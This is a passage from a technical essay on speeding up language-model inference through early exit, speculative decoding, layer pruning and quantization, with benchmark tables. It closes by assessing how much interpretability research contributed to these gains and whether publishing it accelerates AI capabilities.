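CALM fills in the keys and values missing from skipped layers by copying the exit state upwards. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected that a shallow state doesn't carry the kind of information deep layers normally receive. Their method, *DEED*, developed at Amazon for models that answer questions about images, keeps each token's last hidden state. When a later token is the first to reach a deeper layer, DEED runs the earlier tokens through that layer with it. They report 30–60% lower latency at comparable or better accuracy. The harm from copying evidently depends on the model, since CALM lost almost nothing by it.

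Either remedy takes time, and published speedups don't always count it. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) acknowledges that its throughput estimate excludes the computation of these keys and values.

SkipDecode, a 2023 method by Luciano Del Corro and colleagues, uses a fixed schedule so that no token needs keys and values that an earlier one failed to compute. According to *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), the model learns in fine-tuning to skip more layers for later tokens. The drawback is that a difficult word late in the text gets few layers, because position determines how many are used.

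The exit test also adds work. The most effective confidence measure in CALM needs the unembedding matrix, which Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, report is 0.4% of the weights in Llama-2-70B, 1.3% in Llama-2-13B and 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a larger vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, one test reads at least as many weights as two of the model's 32 layers, so testing after every layer would add more reads than exiting early could save.

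The hardest problem is batching, because the tokens in a batch are ready to exit at different depths. If each token independently has a 90% chance of exiting early, every token in a batch of 16 exits early in 19% of steps, but in a batch of 64 this happens in only 0.1% of steps.

Miao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models*, tried the simplest policy. They added CALM to the open-source server vLLM and let a batch exit only once every sequence in it had passed the confidence test. With a 12-layer T5 model and hidden-state similarity as the test, throughput rose from 1,118 to 1,403 tokens a second, a factor of 1.25. In their separate test of text quality, the same rule skipped 57% of the decoder layers, which could in principle make the decoder 2.3 times as fast. (The paper also lists 1,778 tokens a second for another test, which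 contradicts its stated maximum of 1.25 and is probably a misprint.)

Other policies make some tokens exit before they meet the criterion for exiting. Liu and colleagues compared several on a version of Llama-2-13B that Meta had trained for early exit. The model processed 64 requests at a time, and tokens could exit after layer 15 of 40. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| When the batch exits | Tokens that exit, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | BBH accuracy |
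|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Each request runs alone | 51% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| When all tokens are ready | 0.5% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| When more than half are ready | 84% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| When any token is ready | 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Waiting until every token passes its confidence test preserves quality but almost never produces an exit. A majority vote forced 17% of the tokens in the mathematics test to exit despite failing their confidence test, and as a result the model could no longer solve the problems.

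The server can also split the batch and let each token follow its own path. *vSkipper* (2026) found that FlexiDepth, a model in which tokens bypass individual layers, skipped 8 of 32 layers on average but generated 21.0% fewer tokens per second with one request and 14.6% fewer with eight. The loss with a single request can't come from tokens in a batch taking different paths, so choosing a path must take more time than skipping layers saves.

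Even an efficient split saves little time when the chip spends its time fetching weights. On an NVIDIA GB200, Llama-2-70B took 25.4 milliseconds per step with 16 requests and 28.1 milliseconds with 47, so processing almost three times as many tokens took only 10% longer. Sending fewer tokens through the deep layers therefore saves almost no time as long as one token still has to pass through them.

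Liu and colleagues' system, DREX, makes tokens wait instead. Tokens that need the deep layers stop at the exit layer, and every few steps the server runs one deep pass for all of them. Meanwhile, a waiting request can continue from the exit layer's best guess, which the deep pass later confirms or discards. If a share $p$ of tokens exits at a fraction $r$ of the depth, a request that runs alone can speed up by at most

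$$\frac{1}{1-p(1-r)},$$

which is 3.1 when 90% of tokens exit a quarter of the way up. With artificially assigned exits of this kind on Llama-2-70B, splitting each step's batch, as vSkipper does, gained at most 7%. DREX reached a speedup of 2.2 when 40% of the guesses were right.

No current model exits that often without a large loss of quality. On models trained for early exit, DREX summarized news 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, with summary scores between 1.4 points lower and 1.0 point higher. On GSM8K, early exit lowered such models' scores by up to 33 points, even without any forced exits. Waiting also makes tokens arrive less evenly. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the longest pauses between tokens grew to 2.64 times their normal length.

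### LayerSkip: reading Llama layer by layer

The models in these tests came from LayerSkip, a 2024 project at Meta. Elhoushi and colleagues first gave Llama 1 7B a programming exercise and applied the unembedding to every layer's hidden state. They cite nostalgebraist's logit lens post and Geva's work on saturation as similar analyses of GPT-2.

Predictions in the earliest layers looked irrelevant, while those in later layers converged on the final token. Some predictions changed along the way. For one token, the model's top choice was "range" from layer 7, something else between layers 22 and 26, and then "range" again. The word "for" at the start of a loop appeared only at layer 32, the last, although it looks easy to predict.

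On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers. A perfect exit rule that added no computation of its own would therefore save about 26% of the computation, for a speedup of at most 1.36 times. The 26% figure comes from a single prompt, but it lies between the limits of 18% and 38% implied by Geva's larger samples from two older models. Elhoushi and colleagues concluded that a better exit rule wouldn't be enough, and that the model itself had to reach its predictions in fewer layers.

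They changed training in two ways. The first is layer dropout, which randomly skips layers so that the model relies less on the later ones. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, layer $\ell$ drops out with probability

$$p_\ell = p_{\max}\left(2^{\ell/(L-1)}-1\right).$$

For a typical $p_{\max}$ of 0.1, the first layer never drops out, a middle layer drops out about 4% of the time, and the last layer 10% of the time.

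The second is an early-exit loss, which also applies the model's single unembedding to intermediate layers during training and penalizes wrong predictions there, with more weight on later layers. Elbayad and CALM had used the same idea, though Elbayad gave every layer its own classifier. Including every layer in every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so the Llama 2 7B run included only every eighth layer in each step and rotated which layers those were.

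The table shows the effect on existing models that were trained further, Llama 2 on 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 on 419 billion. The middle layer is layer 16 of 32. NaturalQuestions is a benchmark of factual questions that need a written answer.

| Model and test | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
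| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, NaturalQuestions | 25.1 | 23.2 | 0.06 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia perplexity | 5.63 | 5.38 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, NaturalQuestions | 30.3 | 27.5 | 0.00 | 4.63 |

Training made the middle layer far better at predicting ordinary text, but its written answers were still mostly wrong. Training also lowered the full model's scores on the question tests, by six points on MMLU for Llama 3. As with deleted layers, multiple-choice scores hide much of the damage. The original Llama 2 7B still scored 38.9 on MMLU from a layer that could hardly predict text.

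### Drafting with early layers, checking with the rest

Exiting early still lowered quality after this training, so Elhoushi and colleagues used the early predictions only as drafts. They built on speculative decoding, which they credit to two 2023 papers, one by Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues and the other by Charlie Chen and colleagues.

1. A fast, less accurate model drafts several tokens, one after another.
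2. The full model processes all the drafted tokens in one parallel pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own prediction at each position.
3. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the full model's own token there, and starts again.

If the model always outputs its most probable token, the text is the same as without drafting. For random sampling, a suitable acceptance rule keeps the probabilities the same. The method is faster because decoding is memory-bound, and checking five tokens together requires fetching the weights once instead of five times.

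Suppose the full model accepts each draft with probability $a$, independently of the others. The first token of a round is certain, the second requires one accepted draft, the third requires two, and so on. With $k$ drafts, the expected number of tokens per check is

$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^k=\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, a round produces 3.36 tokens on average. If drafting each token takes a fraction $c$ of the time of a full pass, a round with $k$ drafted tokens takes as long as $1+kc$ full passes. With $c=0.25$ that is two passes, so the speedup is about 1.7. With $c=0.05$ it would be 2.8. Drafting more tokens doesn't necessarily help, because a later token counts only if all the earlier ones were right. With twelve drafted tokens and $c=0.25$, the speedup would fall to 1.2.

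LayerSkip is a self-speculative method in which the model's early layers draft tokens and the remaining layers check them. It needs no second model and only one KV cache, and the check can start from the hidden states already computed during drafting. In CPU tests, this reuse cut the time per token by 5–11%.

The next table gives some of the measured speedups over the ordinary model.

| Model and task | Exit layer | Drafts per check | Drafts accepted | Speedup |
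|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, news summaries | 8 of 32 | 12 | 68.9% | 1.86 |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 8 of 32 | 6 | 67.1% | 1.83 |
| Llama 2 13B, news summaries | 15 of 40 | 12 | 74.5% | 1.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, very short summaries | 15 of 40 | 4 | 67.7% | 1.34 |
| Llama 2 7B design, trained from scratch, news summaries | 8 of 32 | – | 77.8% | 2.16 |
| 1.5B model, turning commands into structured form | 6 of 24 | 8 | 76.0% | 2.00 |

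The acceptance rates here make sense as the share of all drafted tokens that the software keeps. They can't be the $a$ in the formula, because it would then predict that the first model gets slower. If they are the share kept, the software in the first row keeps about 8.3 of 12 drafted tokens and adds one of its own, in the time of four full passes. That allows a speedup of up to 2.3, reasonably close to the measured 1.86.

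The highest figure, 2.16, comes from a model trained on only 26 billion tokens, about 1% as many as the real Llama 2, so it is weak evidence of how much a fully trained model would gain.

Exiting at an earlier layer makes drafts faster but less accurate. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full model accepted 98.9% of the drafts from layer 18 of 24, but the speedup was only 1.24 times because each draft used three-quarters of the layers. Drafts from layer 6 were accepted less often but gave a speedup of 2.0 times. Checking the layer-6 drafts raised the share of exactly correct answers from 62.9% to 82.9%. The original model scored 85.9%, so the special training itself lowered the score by three points, which checking cannot recover.

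Draft & Verify, a 2023 method by Jun Zhang and colleagues, also drafts with part of the model, but it skips some intermediate layers and needs no retraining. On Llama 2 13B, it sped up news summarization by a factor of 1.56, compared with 1.81 for LayerSkip. On very short summaries, its speedup was 1.48, compared with LayerSkip's 1.34.

### Draft models, draft heads and multi-token prediction

In speculative decoding, the draft can come from any source that is fast and often right. Early layers don't need to contain information about the final prediction, and several alternatives to drafting with them are unrelated to the logit lens.

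The original version of speculative decoding uses a separate, smaller model to draft tokens. It requires no knowledge of the large model's internals, and it needs no retraining if a suitable small model exists, but the server has to hold two models and two KV caches.

EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3 instead attach a small trained draft head to the full model. The head drafts with a single layer, so each draft takes little compute. In Llama-2-70B, one layer is about an eightieth of the depth, while LayerSkip's exits in the table above are a quarter to three-eighths of the way through the model. The head also leaves the original weights unchanged, so the model can't lose quality as LayerSkip's retrained models did. vLLM can run EAGLE heads that others have published.

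Multi-token prediction builds drafting into the original training. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has an extra module trained to predict the token after next. DeepSeek introduced it mainly to improve training, and an operator can leave it out at inference. When DeepSeek used it for drafting, the full model accepted 85–90% of the drafts, and generation became 1.8 times as fast. With one drafted token per check, the formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per check, which is close to the measured speedup, so the module must take very little time.

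All these methods work best when the chip has spare computing capacity. In large batches, every rejected draft takes up computation that another request could have used. Liu and colleagues measured this effect for EAGLE-3 on Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with DREX under the artificial exit pattern, in which 90% of tokens exit a quarter of the way through the layers. The larger batch size is the maximum that fits in the GPU's memory.

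| Speedup on Llama-3.1-8B | 16 requests | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3, random sampling | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| EAGLE-3, most probable token | 2.26 | 1.32 |
| DREX with artificial exits, random sampling | 1.18 | 1.79 |
| DREX with artificial exits, most probable token | 1.30 | 1.93 |

Early exit benefits from large batches because a token that exits skips the deep layers, whereas every drafted token passes through them. But the DREX rows describe a model that doesn't exist yet, and they hold only if users accept whatever the early layers produce.

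With real LayerSkip models, DREX gave speedups 9–63% larger than EAGLE's for news summaries at full memory, but EAGLE was ahead with 16 requests. EAGLE was also ahead on book text with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, by 24–36% when DREX used a strict exit threshold. Unlike DREX, EAGLE leaves the full model's text or its probabilities unchanged.

The fairest comparison for LayerSkip's own method is DREX with trusted exits turned off, so that the full model checks every draft. In that form, DREX matched EAGLE on summaries with Llama-2-70B in batches of 64 or more. LayerSkip is harder to adopt because it has to change the model's weights, whereas an operator can add a draft head to a finished model. Miao and colleagues remarked in 2024 that very few open early-exit models existed.

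### Exit rules based on lens readings

Some interpretability researchers have kept looking for better exit rules. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what a transformer computes after its top prediction has settled. They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and recorded the layer at which each of the five highest-ranked tokens settled into its final rank. They considered only cases in which the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers. In these cases, the top token tended to settle first, then the second, then the third.

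They explain the order as a sequence of separate tasks, in which the model determines one rank and then switches to the next. A simple classifier could tell from a hidden state which rank the model was working on, with 91.4% accuracy compared with 20% for guessing. They also tested the idea by taking two tokens with the same final prediction and inserting the hidden state of the one that settled early into the run for the other. The second prediction often settled at once if the inserted state came from the settling layer or a later one, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

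The order also appeared, more weakly, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights, which makes a simpler explanation plausible. Lower-ranked tokens usually have scores closer together, so small additions in late layers can still reorder them after the top token has stopped changing.

Computation stops at the first layer that the classifier assigns to the second task. The classifier is tiny compared with an unembedding, so running it often adds little computation. The table shows the highest next-word accuracy each rule reached, with the speedup at that setting.

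| Exit rule | Accuracy | Speedup, counted in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 35.9% | 1.126 |
| Similarity of successive hidden states | 37.5% | 1.003 |
| Classifier for the second task | 40.0% | 1.185 |

A speedup of 1.185 means skipping about 16% of the layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues ran all the layers and counted how many a real system could have skipped, so their result doesn't account for the keys and values that would be missing from skipped layers, or for any effect of batching.

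The finding also suggests a drawback of early exit that tests of the top token miss. Software that samples at random sometimes picks the second or third token, and early exit skips the layers that would have ranked them. When the top token was wrong, the second was right 32.0% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, but only 17.1% of the time if the last layer determined it.

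Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, started from the observation that on multiple-choice questions, a trained classifier could find the answer in hidden states several layers before the logit lens could. They suspected that a linear readout was too simple and used the model's own upper layers instead. At a chosen layer, SimLens keeps only the prompt's first token and its last, where the answer will appear, and runs these two through the remaining layers.

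In LLaMA-7B, SimLens reached the full model's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, by layer 18, while the logit lens only began to improve at layer 21. Without the first token, a typical attention sink, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and by 38 points in one case. The paper's headline gain of 43.2 points over reading the same layer directly overstates its advantage, because the direct reading could name any token in the vocabulary and so scored 0%, well below chance, on one set of yes-or-no questions. With newer models and a choice restricted to the possible answers, SimLens's accuracy at its best layer was within about a point of the logit lens's at its best layer, though SimLens's best layer was usually several layers earlier.

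SimExit, the accompanying exit method, uses a trained approximation of SimLens that takes little compute and checks its confidence every few layers. Once the confidence is high enough, the software drops the rest of the prompt and runs the remaining layers on only two tokens. Across two models and three sets of questions, the average speedup was 1.15 times at the most accurate settings and 1.40 times with up to one point of accuracy lost. Both speedups are based on the amount of computation, not measured time.

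SimExit avoids the usual obstacles because it produces only one token, so no later token needs the keys and values of the discarded prompt. For longer answers, the software would have to compute them, which Ma and colleagues say could erase the gain. They recommend the method for tasks such as moderation or checking whether a document supports an answer.

### Less room in newer models

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how much early exit could save in models without special training. They gave their exit rule the final layer's scores in advance. The rule stopped at the first layer whose scores for the whole vocabulary were similar enough to the final ones, and they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five points.

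| Model | MMLU, full and early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K, full and early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% and 38% | 4.69% | 21% and 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% and 52% | 0.18% | 37% and 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% and 73% | 0.32% | 85% and 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% and 39% | 0.10% | 54% and 51% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74% and 69% | 7.26% | 61% and 57% | 4.48% |

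Wei and colleagues call these upper bounds, but they apply only to this kind of rule. Similarity across the whole vocabulary is a poor guide to which token ranks first. A rule that stopped once the top token had settled would save about 26% in LayerSkip's example and leave the text unchanged, apart from any effect of the missing keys and values. The decline over time isn't steady, since gpt-oss-20b is among the newest models in the table and allowed the most skipping. Each test used only 100 questions.

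There is better evidence that longer training makes intermediate layers harder to read. Wei and colleagues found that Pythia-12B's middle layers grew less similar to its last layer over the course of training. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three amounts of text and found that more text improved the last layer's perplexity but made the middle layer's much worse. That could explain why the middle layer of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 110,000 on Wikipedia, against 1,900 for Llama 2 7B. As the tuned lens had shown, high perplexity under the model's own unembedding doesn't prove that the information is missing. But exiting at that layer requires training something to read the information, and in Elhoushi's experiment the early-exit loss kept the middle layer's perplexity from getting worse.

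## How much of the gain interpretability accounts for

Most methods for running a model in fewer bits or with fewer layers draw on more than one source. How much interpretability contributed to each one depends on what the method required and what else was available. The table answers the four questions for nine methods. In the first five rows, the relevant finding is that activations contain very large values. In the last four, it is that intermediate layers often already hold the final prediction, or that later layers change the hidden state little.

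| Method | Who made the finding, and why | Do the method's authors cite it as a reason? | Is the method worse without it? | How good is a rival that ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Dettmers and colleagues, to learn why 8-bit models failed | Yes, their own analysis | Yes: perplexity 16.48 instead of 12.45 at 13 billion parameters | Zeropoint scaling reaches 13.47 |
| SmoothQuant | Quantization engineers, mostly for the same reason | Yes | Yes: accuracy 35.5% instead of 66.8% on OPT-175B | 8-bit floating point loses little, but on other models |
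| AWQ | Lin and colleagues, for compression | Yes, their own experiment | Clearly at 3 bits, slightly at 4 | GPTQ comes within 0.03 at 4 bits |
| Rotations (QuaRot) | Quantization engineers found the outliers, compression researchers the rotation | Yes, that outliers exist | It never uses their location | NVFP4's small blocks do better unrotated |
| Block formats | Chip designers, concerned about dynamic range | Not in the MX standard; DeepSeek cites outlier studies | They never use it | They are such a rival themselves |
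| Geva's exit rule | Geva and colleagues, to explain feed-forward networks | Yes | Untested | An ordinary classifier does equally well |
| CALM | Geva and colleagues, for the same reason | Yes, as one motivation | No: the measure credited to Geva did worst on summaries | The Depth-Adaptive Transformer came almost three years earlier |
| LayerSkip | Nostalgebraist and Geva, to explain GPT-2 | Partly, next to its own readings of Llama | Untested | Draft heads do as well or better in most tests |
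| Layer pruning | Nostalgebraist and Belrose for predictions, Men and Chen for similarity | Gromov cites the lenses, Men doesn't | Hardly, after healing | Deleting the deepest layers except the last does about as well |

SmoothQuant's large gain comes from OPT-175B, whose outliers are unusually harmful. BLOOM-176B and the Cohere group's largest model lost little or no accuracy under simple 8-bit rounding. A company that trains its own models could therefore have avoided much of the problem with different training settings, although nobody had shown this in 2022.

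Interpretability's contribution to rotation is harder to judge. Ashkboos and colleagues used rotation because they knew about the outliers, but an engineer who knew only that quantizing activations to 4 bits fails could also have tried a random rotation.

The LayerSkip team could probably have developed their method without reading predictions from Llama's layers, though nobody has tested this. I think so because in 2019, before the logit lens existed, Elbayad and colleagues had already trained every decoder layer to predict the next token.

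Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions outside interpretability "that would not have been taken otherwise". They also want it to beat standard baselines, and cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods do. Geva's exit rule doesn't beat standard baselines, and CALM probably doesn't meet the condition about decisions, since Schuster and Fisch had already published an early-exit method for classification in 2021.

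### Broad and narrow credit

If interpretability includes any study of a model's internals, it deserves much of the credit for LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant and some for AWQ. All three began with measurements of activations or tests of which weights matter, and they lose accuracy without the step that uses those findings. Interpretability contributed less to rotations, which rely only on the existence of outliers, and almost nothing to block formats. It also contributed to layer pruning, because engineers choose which layers to remove by comparing hidden states, although fine-tuning the model after pruning ("healing") makes that comparison nearly unnecessary.

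Interpretability in the narrow sense, meaning work whose main aim was to explain how the model computes, deserves almost no credit for quantization. Xiao, Lin and their colleagues wanted smaller or faster models. Dettmers had mixed aims, but started from a failed 8-bit run. The groups that analysed BERT described outlier dimensions before him, and he cites them. But their largest model had 770 million parameters, and he needed to know what happens in models ten or a hundred times that size.

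Narrow-sense work deserves more credit for early exit and layer pruning, because nostalgebraist, Geva and Belrose all wanted to explain models and engineers cited their findings. But those findings didn't improve the results much. Engineers themselves had usually made the findings their methods depended on, and they usually had another way to get the same saving when a finding came from researchers trying to explain the model.

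In the broad sense, even sorting channels by size can count as mechanistic interpretability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that tags more than 200 papers, lists efficiency as one of three main uses of mechanistic interpretability, alongside alignment and capability. One of its categories is magnitude analysis, based on the assumption that larger values inside a model usually have more influence. The survey places LLM.int8(), LayerSkip and ShortGPT's block influence score in this category. It calls magnitude analysis a lightweight heuristic that doesn't prove a component is necessary. It also wrongly describes LayerSkip as using learnable gates to skip layers.

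Two of the survey's other examples are closer to the narrow sense.

- **Retrieval heads.** Researchers used circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a model that jointly produce a behaviour, to find the attention heads that a model needs for long texts. The remaining heads can then work with a KV cache of fixed length, which saves memory.
- **LSAQ.** This method projects each layer onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and compares the resulting distributions to find sensitive layers. It keeps those layers in higher precision and compresses the others more.

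Both methods use a tool designed to explain models to decide where inference can use fewer resources. To count as a contribution under the fourth question, they would also have to beat simpler ways of choosing heads or layers. Zhang and colleagues concede that it is still unclear whether any practical task requires mechanistic interpretability.

### What a finding adds to the saving

A 4-bit weight uses a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit weight, whether or not anyone understands how the model works. An interpretability finding can only change how much engineers can lower precision before quality falls too far. Its value is therefore the difference between the lowest acceptable precision with the finding and without it.

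For W4A16, this gap is small. Plain rounding with groups of 128 weights added 0.26 to Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 4 bits and 1.19 at 3 bits, so one more bit per weight reduced the damage by a factor of about 4.6. AWQ, which takes account of large activations, reduced it by a factor of 2.0 at 4 bits and 1.5 at 3 bits. If every bit reduces the damage by the same factor, AWQ's improvement is worth

$$\frac{\ln 2.0}{\ln 4.6} \approx 0.45 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 4.6} \approx 0.3$$

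bits per weight. The 70-billion-parameter model also gives about 0.3. Around 4 bits, that is 7 to 11% of the memory for weights, and at most about the same share of the time per generated token. GPTQ, which uses no account of outliers, achieves most of this too. AWQ's lead over it is worth only about a tenth of a bit.

The gap is much wider with 4-bit activations, because GPTQ alone fails completely when weights and activations are both 4-bit (W4A4), while SpinQuant loses little. Without a way to handle outliers, engineers would have to keep activations at 8 bits. On a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, they would lose half the available arithmetic speed.

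Whether anyone notices the difference depends on how the model runs. Suppose the sixteen TPU v5e chips from the earlier LLaMA 3-70B example could multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Suppose also that a user sends a 2,000-token prompt and gets a 200-token reply. The table gives the ideal chip time per request, including the time to read a 16-bit KV cache.

| Requests at once | W4A16 | W4A4 | Time saved |
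|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 ms | 566 ms | 11% |
| 240 | 101 ms | 34 ms | 66% |

All the time saved comes from processing the prompt, which takes 89 ms at W4A16 and 22 ms at W4A4. With a single user, the chips spend another 543 ms fetching weights for the reply, which 4-bit activations don't shorten. With 240 users, all the requests share each fetch of the weights, so generating a reply takes only 12 ms of chip time per request, and processing the prompt takes most of the time. Longer replies would reduce the advantage, because the chips would spend more time reading the cache. With long prompts and short replies, though, a company could serve about three times as many users with the same chips.

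Even in this favourable case, engineers needed only a fairly basic finding, that a few extreme activations cause the damage. Bondarenko and colleagues had worked that out in 2021.

The same distinction applies to removing layers. Deleting 20 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers removes a quarter of the computation regardless of which 20 they are, and knowledge of the hidden states can help only with preserving quality. For early exit, reading predictions from intermediate layers, which is interpretability in the narrow sense, saved no computation itself. But it showed the LayerSkip team that even a perfect exit rule would save only about 26% of the computation in their example, so they changed how the model was trained instead.

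### Quantization in the total fall in costs

These gains are part of a much larger fall in the cost of inference. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that Guido Appenzeller published on the blog of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He estimated that the price of using a model with a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024, a factor of 1,000. Appenzeller names six causes: better GPUs, the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, better software, smaller models of equal quality, better training, and competition from open models.

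Moving from 16 to 4 bits makes the weights four times smaller. If prices fell fourfold as a result, the other causes would still have to account for a factor of 250. Quantization's share would then be about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up. The share could be larger, because the freed memory also allows larger batches. But not every provider uses 4 bits, and only part of the gain from 4 bits depends on handling outliers. QuaRot, which made 4-bit activations practical, came out only in 2024, too late to explain much of the fall in prices.

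Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made a more careful estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market, then calculated how fast the total fell for a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. To reduce the effect of competition, they looked separately at open models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can host them. They then removed the effect of hardware, using an earlier estimate that its cost falls by 30% a year.

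The table shows by what factor prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and AIME contains competition mathematics problems. "Leading models" are those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All leading models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Leading open models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
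| Leading open models, without hardware | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| All open models, without hardware | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |

Hardware thus accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year and algorithmic progress for slightly more than 3. The first two rows differ by a factor of 1.2 on one benchmark and 2.5 on the other, which would be the effect of competition. These estimates are all very uncertain. In the last row, which includes open models that were never the best value, the central estimate for GPQA-Diamond is a slight rise in price.

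Gundlach and colleagues support their factor of 3 with a study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, and over two years it would be a factor of only about 1.8 a year.

"Algorithmic progress" here means any technical improvement other than hardware, such as better training data, distillation or mixture-of-experts designs. It must also include quantization, batching and faster kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip), because the calculation has no other place for them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, likewise combines mixtures of experts, faster attention software, speculative decoding and quantization in a single technology term. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calls the extent of algorithmic progress in inference an open question.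 These estimates are too coarse to isolate the effect of quantization, let alone the effect of handling outliers.

Two papers on energy use suggest that using a smaller model can save more energy than quantization. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging inference by the energy used per token, compares several ways of running a model with about 65 billion parameters. Quantization alone cuts energy per token by a factor of about 2.9, and compressing the KV cache alone cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. Distillation cuts it by a further factor of 10 to 35, but the smaller model is less capable. The paper describes these figures as illustrative, since the set-ups differ in more than one respect and some entries are rough projections. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates that better algorithms and architectures reduced energy per query by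 a factor of 1.5 to 10, and treats hardware and serving software separately. It estimates that distillation reduces energy by a factor of 5 to 10.

If algorithmic progress reduces the price by a factor of 3.2 a year, the 7 to 11% that AWQ's use of activations saves a single user is roughly equal to one month of that progress. The threefold gain from 4-bit activations on a busy server is equal to about eleven months, but this assumes ideal chips and requests with long prompts and short replies.

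### Whether publishing interpretability speeds up AI

A gain of eleven months would matter to people who worry about the pace of AI development. Many interpretability researchers hope to make AI safer, and some fear that their results also help companies build more powerful systems. The 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but that if it succeeds, researchers will find serious capability gains before they make AI safe. The post says they should then share such results only within a network of people who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

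In April of that year, alignment researchers on the forum LessWrong debated whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all. Advocates of caution argued that engineers can improve a system more easily once they understand it, and one participant gave better quantization as an example. Advocates of publishing replied that secrecy would hold back a young field, and that past advances had come mostly from high-level ideas and trial and error. The cautious side answered that interpretability had perhaps contributed so little because it was still too weak to be much use for anything, including safety.

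In another discussion, a sceptic claimed that transparency research had had practically no effect on capabilities, and challenged the other side to name one state-of-the-art advance that this research had decisively influenced. The other side named Hyena, an architecture that replaces attention with an operation whose compute requirements grow more slowly as texts get longer.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* reports that Hyena builds on an earlier architecture called H3, and that the Hyena and H3 papers both credit Anthropic's research on induction heads. These attention heads continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. The H3 paper uses a sketch of a small attention model inspired by that research, and the Hyena paper says the work would not have been possible without research of this kind.

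This case is stronger than any of the nine methods on the first two questions. Anthropic's researchers wanted to explain how transformers learn from context, and the designers of both architectures cite the result prominently. The evidence on the last two questions is thin. Researchers tend to give credit generously, and an acknowledgement can't show that nobody would have designed H3 without induction heads. One commenter replied that other researchers had also credited interpretability for their advances, but as far as he knew, none of these advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept working as models grew. That was an informal judgement about the models of the time, and it doesn't settle how much H3 contributed to later architectures.

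Judging by the nine methods, the sceptic's claim is wrong in the broad sense, since SmoothQuant, for example, depends on a study of activations. In the narrow sense, the claim is nearly right. The best counterexample is probably Bondarenko and colleagues' gated attention, which is not in the table. It builds on Clark's idea that attention heads sometimes need to do nothing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has similar gates, but the idea would count as a decisive influence only if it were Alibaba's reason for adding them, and the similarity doesn't establish that.

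The sceptic also proposed settling such disputes by measuring a model's general capabilities and its safety to see which of them a technique improves. This test would miss the gains from efficiency methods. SmoothQuant leaves accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, so it would appear to have no effect on capabilities, although it lets a company run the same model on half as many chips. Cheaper inference can also improve results, because companies can spend the savings on larger models or longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that at a fixed cost, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did overall.

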